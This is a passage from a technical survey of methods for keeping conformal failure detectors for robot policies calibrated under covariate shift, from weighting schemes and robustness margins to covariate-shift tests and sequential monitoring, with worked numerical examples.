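Tibshirani and colleagues give a condition under which an engineer can ignore the high-dimensional part of the covariate. Let Z be a short description of the scene and X the image. Suppose Z affects the outcome only through X, and the distribution of X given Z, r(x | z), is the same in old and new scenes. The joint density of Z and X is then q(z)r(x | z) in new scenes and p(z)r(x | z) in old ones. Dividing the first by the second cancels r and leaves q(z)/p(z), so the engineer only has to estimate this ratio.

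An engineer can test the condition on the images without any outcomes, by training a domain classifier to tell old scenes from new ones with the same Z. If the condition holds, the classifier should do no better than chance. The condition may pass this test if Z is the lamp setting and nothing else changed, but it will fail if the new kitchens also have different tiles.

This condition makes the ratio easier to estimate but doesn't improve overlap. The ratio for Z equals the ratio for the full image, so the weights and the effective sample size are the same, and the ceiling calculated from *VLA-Scope* still applies.

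To improve overlap, the engineer has to discard features that differ between old and new scenes but do not affect the robot. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the corresponding idea in causal inference, called a prognostic score, which summarizes everything in the covariates that is relevant to the outcome. For a failure detector, rollouts with the same summary must have the same distribution of detector scores and success, whatever else is in the image.

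Suppose that blue tiles appear in 5% of old scenes and 95% of new ones, independently of clutter, and do not affect the robot. With the shares of clear and cluttered tables from the running example, weighting on clutter alone gives an effective sample size of 39% of the old rollouts. Weighting on both clutter and tiles is also valid, but it reduces the effective sample size to 2%.

Dropping a feature that matters breaks the covariate-shift assumption. Suppose the camera is mounted low in 10% of old scenes and 50% of new ones, while clutter is equally common in both. Success is equally likely at either camera height, but every success with a low camera scores higher than every success with a high one. Weighting on clutter alone gives all rollouts the same weight. With 100 calibration successes, ten of them from low cameras, the threshold for a 10% false-alarm target is the lowest of those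 ten scores. Half of the successes in new scenes have a low camera, and each of these exceeds the threshold with probability 10/11, so the false-alarm rate is 45%. Including camera height in the weights raises the threshold to the second-highest of the ten scores and lowers the rate to 9%.

The effective sample size does not reveal the mistake, because it is 100 when the weights are equal. In a similar case in *VLA-Scope*, the classifier flagged 170 of 200 changed instructions, but only 18 (9%) when it used the image alone. That is close to the 6.2% it flagged for original inputs. The ceiling calculation for these inputs then gives 99% instead of 9%, even though the policy still receives the changed instructions.

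When an engineer chooses a few scene descriptors, such as clutter, light and camera height, someone can examine the assumption behind each omission. Principal components are a more automatic choice. They are the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, and an engineer could keep the first 20 or 30. But these directions aren't necessarily the relevant ones. The wall may account for much of the variation between images and a spatula beside the towel for very little, so the retained components could represent the wall but not the spatula. Components computed from old images are also unlikely to represent something that never varied in those images, such as the colour of the towel.

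*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that a reversible transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged, so an embedding can improve overlap only by discarding information. Whether that loss is harmless depends on the robot and the failure score.

An engineer could also use old successes to learn which features predict the rollout score, for example with regularised quantile regression, and base the weights on those features. If clutter and tiles both varied in the old data, the engineer could find that clutter matters and tiles do not. This method cannot estimate the effect of a feature that was the same in every old scene.

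### Weighting groups of scenes

The simplest reduced covariate is a group label, such as the type of table or the kind of change. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* replaces the general likelihood ratio with group shares. Let nₖ be the number of calibration successes in group k and qₖ the group's share of successes in new scenes. Each calibration success in group k gets the weight qₖ/nₖ, and the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores. If a group has no calibration successes, the method assigns its share qₖ to an infinite score. It adds no further weight at infinity for the current rollout, so the threshold is the same in every scene and the detector doesn't need to know the current group.

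The paper proves that, for fixed group sizes, the error rate is at most α plus the largest qₖ/nₖ. This bound can be much tighter than the total-variation bound. With ten equally common groups and 1,000 calibration rollouts, estimating the old shares from a separate sample of 1,000 adds about 4 percentage points to the total-variation bound. The group bound exceeds α by only 0.1 points.

In the running example, cluttered tables account for 56% of new successes and 12 of the 100 calibration successes. Each of those 12 has a weight of 4.7%, so a 10% target bounds the false-alarm rate at 14.7%. The actual rate is 13%, as calculated earlier without the share at infinity. Lowering the target to 5.3% reduces the bound to 10% and the actual rate to 9%, the same as when that share is included.

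One small group can weaken the guarantee even if all the others are large. In the paper's simulation, one group had a single calibration score and every other group had 100. Coverage fell about as much as when every group had only one score. The simulation was deliberately a worst case, with the single score likely to lie near the threshold.

The group shares can come from unlabelled data. With m independent draws from the new population, the proved penalty grows by 1/(m + 1), or about 2 percentage points for 50 draws. But for a failure detector, the draws would have to come from successful rollouts. Photographs of new tables give the shares among all rollouts, so the engineer has to multiply each share by the group's old success rate and rescale the results to sum to 1. The paper's bound does not cover errors in those success rates.

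The groups could be the seven kinds of change in *VLA-Scope*, if the team had calibration successes for each. The 200 rollouts with a changed camera produced 45 successes. If such rollouts made up half of the successes at a new site, each of the 45 would have a weight of 1.1%, a small penalty. If the team had no successes with a changed camera, half of the total weight would be on an infinite score and the alarm would never sound. Collecting a modest number of successes under deliberately varied conditions can therefore help more than improving the estimate of the ratio.

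The guarantee still requires successes within a group to have the same score distribution in old and new scenes. This may not hold if "changed camera" means a mount 5 cm higher in the calibration data but a camera on the opposite wall at the new site. Errors in automatic labels can also make the distributions differ. The classifier in *VLA-Scope* named the right kind of change for 91% of changed inputs, so each predicted group contains some rollouts of other kinds, and their proportions would differ from site to site.

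### Reconstruction loss as a weight

Some methods avoid the likelihood ratio and weight images by how unusual they look. Alijani and Najjaran (2025), in *WQLCP*, use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. The reconstruction loss L(x) is the squared difference between the image and its reproduction, and tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. The weight of calibration image xⱼ is proportional to

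L(xⱼ) / (L(x_new) + ε),

where x_new is the test image and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

This is a heuristic, because a ratio of reconstruction losses is not a ratio of probabilities. For any one test image, the denominator is the same for every calibration image, so it cancels when the method divides by the total weight. The method also has no share of weight at infinity through which the denominator could still affect the result. The weighted quantile therefore depends only on the calibration images and would be the same for any new scene. Another part of the method does respond to the new images. It multiplies the test scores by a high quantile of the reconstruction losses in the whole test set whenever that quantile exceeds 1.

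Alijani and Najjaran state that the method preserves the finite-sample guarantees of conformal prediction, but they give no proof. They do not show that the weights approximate the likelihood ratio, or bound the loss of coverage when the weights don't.

The tests measured coverage, which is how often a set of predicted labels contained the correct label for an image. The target was 90%. The heuristic's coverage was 95% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 94% on a newer collection of similar ones. It fell to 85% on paintings, sketches and other renditions, and to 74% on photographs selected because they mislead classifiers. The paper's weighted conformal baseline did worse on both difficult sets, with 75% and 65%. The heuristic may therefore be useful in practice, but it missed the correct label for 26% of the hardest images instead of the intended 10%.

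Weights based on reconstruction loss can be wrong for an alarm. In the running example, if cluttered tables have three times the reconstruction loss of clear ones, each cluttered-table success counts three times as much as a clear-table success, whether cluttered tables make up 20% or 70% of new scenes. At 70%, the correct factor is 9.3. With the weighted quantile alone, the threshold for a 10% target is the eighth of the 12 cluttered-table scores, and the false-alarm rate is 22%.

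## Safeguards when the ratio cannot be trusted

Several methods account for errors in the likelihood ratio or avoid estimating it. Most raise the alarm threshold, so they give fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

### A range for each weight

In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), Park, Lee and colleagues replace each estimated weight with an interval that should contain the true one, then look for a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within the intervals. Their method predicts sets of image labels, but an engineer could adapt it to a failure detector as follows.

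1. Use a domain classifier's output to divide the covariates into bins. Count the held-out old and new rollouts in each bin, and use the counts to calculate a lower and an upper limit for the ratio there.
2. For a candidate threshold, give each calibration success above it the upper weight and every other calibration success the lower weight. This is the worst case, because it makes false alarms look as common as the intervals allow.
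3. Keep each calibration success with probability w/b, where w is its weight and b is the largest possible weight. If the weights are correct, the rollouts that remain are a random sample of successes from new scenes.
4. Count the false alarms among them and compute an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate. Choose the lowest threshold for which this limit is at most α.

The guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration set, which is stricter than the average guarantee of weighted conformal prediction. It assumes that the intervals contain the true ratio, rather than that the ratio is known. It still assumes covariate shift and overlap.

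Step 3 discards a lot of data. In the running example, it keeps all 12 successes from cluttered tables but only about nine of the 88 from clear tables, even if the weights are known exactly. Showing with 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10% takes at least 22 rollouts without a false alarm, so the roughly 21 that remain are too few. Park and colleagues used a much higher confidence level, which would raise the minimum to 116, but they had 20,000 or 50,000 calibration images.

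Even without step 3, wide intervals can keep the alarm from ever sounding at cluttered tables. As noted earlier, 200 old and 50 new rollouts might only narrow the weight of a cluttered-table success to between 5 and 19 times that of a clear-table one. If the engineer applies the worst case to the ordinary weighted threshold, the current rollout at a cluttered table gets weight 19, the 12 cluttered-table successes get 5 each and the 88 clear-table ones get 1 each. The current rollout then has 19/167, or 11%, of the total weight. That exceeds the 10% target, so the alarm never sounds. With ten times as many rollouts, the factor might lie between 7.5 and 12, and the threshold would be the 12th cluttered-table score instead of the 11th.

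In the image tests, the interval method kept the average error below its 10% target in all nine shifts. When the new images were all sketches, the error was 14.2% without weights, 11.6% with ordinary weights and 7.8% with intervals. The prediction sets grew from 13 to 19 to 40 of the 345 possible labels. Larger sets correspond to a higher alarm threshold. Part of the increase in set size comes from the stricter guarantee rather than from uncertainty about the ratio.

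*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) studies shifts in how common each class is, and shows that a tighter confidence region for the weights gives smaller prediction sets with the same guarantee. But Park and colleagues' intervals for the weights also depend on how much the densities vary within a bin. Park and colleagues set the allowance for this variation by hand and leave a rigorous way to estimate it for future work.

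### Learning the threshold directly

A threshold can also be a function h(x) that the engineer fits to data. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, do this without estimating the ratio as a separate step. For a failure detector, their method, LR-QR, would choose h and a positive number β to minimise

(average pinball loss over calibration successes) + λ · [(average of β²h² over old covariates) − 2 · (average of βh over new covariates)].

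The pinball loss grows by 1 − α for each unit a score is above the threshold h and by α for each unit it is below. Minimizing this loss alone makes h approximate the 1 − α quantile of the scores at each x. The term in brackets equals the average squared difference between βh and w over old scenes, apart from a constant. It pulls h towards a multiple of the likelihood ratio w, and λ controls how strongly.

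To see why this controls false alarms, suppose that h can be any weighted sum of some fixed features, that one such sum equals w, and that there is no sampling error. At the minimum, a tiny change to h in the direction of w leaves the objective unchanged. Combining this condition with the matching one for β gives

Eₛ[w(X) · (1{V ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 2λβ · E[(w(X) − βh(X))²],

where Eₛ averages over old successes and E over all old rollouts. Since w turns old successes into new ones up to a constant, the left side is proportional to the share of new successes without an alarm, minus the target share of 1 − α. The right side can't be negative, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. As with the domain classifier, the averages in brackets must include failed rollouts.

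In practice, the guarantee is approximate. Joshi and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most the sampling errors plus a term proportional to the average distance between the ratio w and the closest function in the chosen class. The engineer no longer needs an accurate estimate of the ratio at every x, but the features must still be able to represent the ratio.

LR-QR did well on high-dimensional data. Each microscope image in the RxRx1 dataset shows cells after one of 1,339 genetic treatments, and lighting and cell shape vary between experiments. Joshi and colleagues took 14 experiments that the image classifier had not trained on and used each in turn as the new population, with the other 13 as the old one. LR-QR learned its threshold from the classifier's internal features. The table shows how far coverage was from its 90% target, averaged over the 14 tests.

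| Method | Average distance from target (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 |
| Doubly robust method of Yang and colleagues | 2.62 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 |
| Worst-case method without weights | 5.25 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 |

Weighted conformal prediction reduced the ordinary method's coverage error by only a quarter, while LR-QR reduced it by about 70%. The table combines deviations above and below the target, so it doesn't show the share of tests in which coverage fell below the target.

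LR-QR's prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so it need not miss more failures and might miss fewer. If clutter is the only feature and λ is small, it nearly sets separate thresholds for clear and cluttered tables, which would catch more failures at the clear ones. The risk is in scenes without overlap, such as one with a green towel. A weighted threshold may become infinite there, but LR-QR still extrapolates a finite one from other towels.

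### An allowance for changed outcomes

Even a perfect ratio can't correct for hidden causes such as slippery worktops. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) keeps the weights for the change in covariates and adds a margin for the change in outcomes. The engineer chooses a radius ρ, which limits how much the distribution of outcomes at each x may change. The method raises the quantile enough to cover the worst change within that limit.

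If ρ is a total variation distance, the false-alarm rate of any threshold can rise by at most ρ, so the engineer aims for α − ρ instead of α. In the running example with a 10% target, a radius ρ of 3 percentage points moves the threshold at a cluttered table from the 11th cluttered-table score to the 12th. The alarm never sounds at cluttered tables once ρ exceeds about 5.5 points, and it never sounds anywhere once ρ reaches 10 points.

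Real changes can easily be larger than that. The slippery worktops in the earlier example raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 35%. Covering this change requires a radius of at least 25 percentage points, and a 10% target doesn't allow a radius that large.

Measuring the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the quantile below 100%, but doesn't help much. The divergence is at least 0.23 nats in this example, so the threshold has to be the 99.6% quantile or higher. A finite threshold then requires about 240 equally weighted successes, and only failures that score above nearly all of them raise an alarm.

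Ai and Ren point out that one can't determine the size of the change from covariates alone. An engineer could roughly estimate ρ by comparing successes from several old kitchens, but a new kitchen may differ from the old ones more than they differ from each other. The radius also covers only the scores of successes. If slipperiness makes success rarer at some tables than at others, the weights for successes are wrong too.

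### Calibrating on unlabelled new rollouts

Running the robot in new scenes produces failure scores as well as images, even if nobody judges the outcomes. An engineer can therefore apply the ordinary conformal rule to the scores from these new rollouts. This only requires future rollouts to be exchangeable with the ones just collected, so the engineer doesn't need a likelihood ratio or the assumptions of overlap and covariate shift. However, the robot has to finish the calibration rollouts with the alarm switched off, and the calibration set then contains failures as well as successes.

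Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse this kind of contamination. For n₀ successes and n₁ failures, their bound is

P(alarm | success) ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the expected share of calibration failures at or below the threshold. If more than a share α of the failures score above the threshold, F₁ is less than 1 − α and the false-alarm rate stays below α. A detector that tends to give failures higher scores than successes will usually meet this condition. It may not if many failures look calm, such as a robot that stops in front of the cup and waits.

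Another, weaker bound holds whatever the failures' scores are. The conformal rule limits alarms to a share α of all new rollouts, so the false-alarm rate is at most α divided by the success rate. With a 60% success rate and an α of 10%, the bound is 16.7%.

The same limit on alarms caps the share of failures the detector can catch at α divided by the failure rate. Suppose 40 of 100 new rollouts fail and every failure scores higher than every success. With α = 10%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the 31st smallest of the 40 failure scores. No success triggers an alarm, but a new failure does with probability 10/41, or 24%. A threshold set from the 60 successes alone would catch every failure, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%.

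An engineer who knows the failure rate might raise α to 46%. If the detector separated failures from successes perfectly, it would then flag all the failures and 10% of the successes. But if it caught only 80% of the failures, it would flag 23% of the successes.

Bashari and colleagues tested much lighter contamination. On six image datasets, with 5% outliers in the calibration data and a target error rate of 1%, the actual error rate was 0.4%. The detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with clean calibration data. Removing the highest 5% of calibration scores without checking them helped it catch more outliers but raised the error rate to 3.6%, because some of the removed scores came from normal cases.

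The Label-Trim method has someone check the highest scores and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 50 labels, it had an error rate of 0.8% and caught 1.8 times as many outliers as using the contaminated data did.

The theory for Label-Trim covers at most α(n + 1) labels, which is ten in the robot example. If a person watches the ten highest-scoring rollouts and removes them as failures, the share of failures caught rises from 24% to 46%. Labeling ten randomly chosen rollouts instead would yield about six successes, too few for a 10% threshold. Bashari and colleagues found that the error rate stayed below its target in their tests even with more labels than the theory covers.

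### Calibrating on deliberately altered scenes

*SAFECAST*, published in August 2026, collected rollouts under changes that a robot might meet later. In simulation, these changes included adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction without changing the task. On a real Franka arm, they also included clutter, new objects and combinations of changes. The policy ran again under each change, so the new rollouts show how it actually behaved.

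The team added these rollouts to the data used to train the *SAFE* probe and calibrate its functional conformal band. In simulation, this raised the number of calibration successes for the π0 policy from 45 to 98. The real-robot sets were much smaller, with 14 original and nine altered successes for π0.

The simulated tests used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes. The table shows the reported ROC-AUC.

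| Policy | *SAFE* | Altered scenes in calibration only | *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.327 | 0.438 | 0.447 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.594 | 0.678 | 0.801 |
| π0, real robot | 0.263 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.550 | 0.658 | 0.666 |

All the improvements over *SAFE* are statistically significant except the largest, from 0.594 to 0.801, which varied too much between runs.

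These numbers measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve that the detector covers as α goes from 0.1 to 0.9. A detector that always sounds the alarm gets zero, whereas guessing gives 0.5 on ordinary ROC-AUC. A higher value can therefore come from a wider range of false-alarm rates, better separation of failures from successes, or both.

*SAFECAST* doesn't list false-alarm rates at the chosen targets, but we can calculate them for π0 in simulation from its other results. It reports that the detectors caught essentially every failure of this policy, and gives the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With 860 failures and 1,546 successes, the false-alarm rate is (860/1,546) · (2/F1 − 2).

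| Target | False-alarm rate, *SAFE* | False-alarm rate, *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |

The ROC-AUC values confirm the calculation. When a detector catches every failure, the area equals its highest false-alarm rate minus its lowest. The calculation gives false-alarm rates of 27% to 59% for *SAFE* and 13% to 58% for *SAFECAST*, so the areas should be about 0.32 and 0.45, which matches the reported 0.327 and 0.447.

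Using altered scenes halved the false-alarm rate without increasing missed failures, but the rate remained above every target in the table. According to the paper, the method does not restore exchangeability. Adding more variety, through changes in lighting, table texture and grammar, usually gave worse results than using distracting objects and rewording alone.

On the real robot, the main problem was missed failures. Judging from the F1 scores for π0 at a 10% target, *SAFE* caught roughly 9–16% of failures and *SAFECAST* caught 18–31%.

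### Testing the covariate-shift premise

Once the robot has completed some rollouts in new scenes, we can test whether the covariate shift assumption holds. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020), an early version of the two-sample test mentioned before, checks whether outcomes at the same x have the same distribution in both populations.

The method uses part of the data to estimate the likelihood ratio and to learn a score that separates old outcomes from new ones at the same x. It then compares each remaining new case with a fresh batch of old cases and computes a weighted conformal p-value. If the distribution of outcomes at each x is unchanged and the ratio is correct, these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and average about one half. A much lower average is evidence that the outcome distribution has changed.

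The test needs outcomes from both populations. In the smallest simulations, with batches of ten, it used 200 new cases and 542 old ones. It also needs an accurate ratio, and when Hu and Lei estimated the ratio with random forests, the test too often rejected the premise when it was true. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) offers a variant with p-values adapted to each covariate value, but it also requires labelled cases from the second population.

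For a failure detector, whether labelling takes extra work depends on which scores the test treats as the outcome. If it uses only the scores of successful rollouts, someone must judge whether each new rollout succeeded. Using the scores of all rollouts avoids this work, since the detector already computes them. Testing all the scores can also expose some hidden causes, such as slippery worktops, because they raise the scores.

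The test result is hard to interpret because higher scores could mean that successes look more unusual, which causes false alarms, or that the robot fails more often, which the detector should report. These two effects can also offset changes elsewhere, so passing the test does not show that the premise is true.

### Monitoring after the move

A single test may miss a problem that begins later. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, provide a monitor that updates after every case. It computes a weighted conformal p-value for each new case and treats the sequence as a series of bets. The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth, and each p-value p multiplies a bet by

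1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. If the outcome distribution is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct, the bettor can't expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. A warning at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

This monitor checks the premise and the ratio together, so a warning doesn't identify which one is wrong. Prinster and colleagues add a second monitor that checks only the covariates. If both monitors give a warning, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor gives one, the outcomes have probably changed. In tests with brightened photographs, the weighted monitor gave no warning under mild and moderate changes but gave one under the most severe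 change.

The covariate monitor needs no labels, but the main monitor needs the outcome of every case it uses. Monitoring false alarms requires judging whether each new rollout succeeded and betting only on the successes. On three datasets with changed outcomes, the main monitor took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change. A robot with 20 successful rollouts a day would take about six to ten days to produce that many, and the false-alarm rate could stay above its target during that time.

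Some of the necessary labels will also be missing, because the alarm stops the rollouts with the highest scores before anyone learns how they would have ended. If the task is safe enough, an engineer can collect some of these labels by letting a random sample of flagged rollouts continue under supervision.
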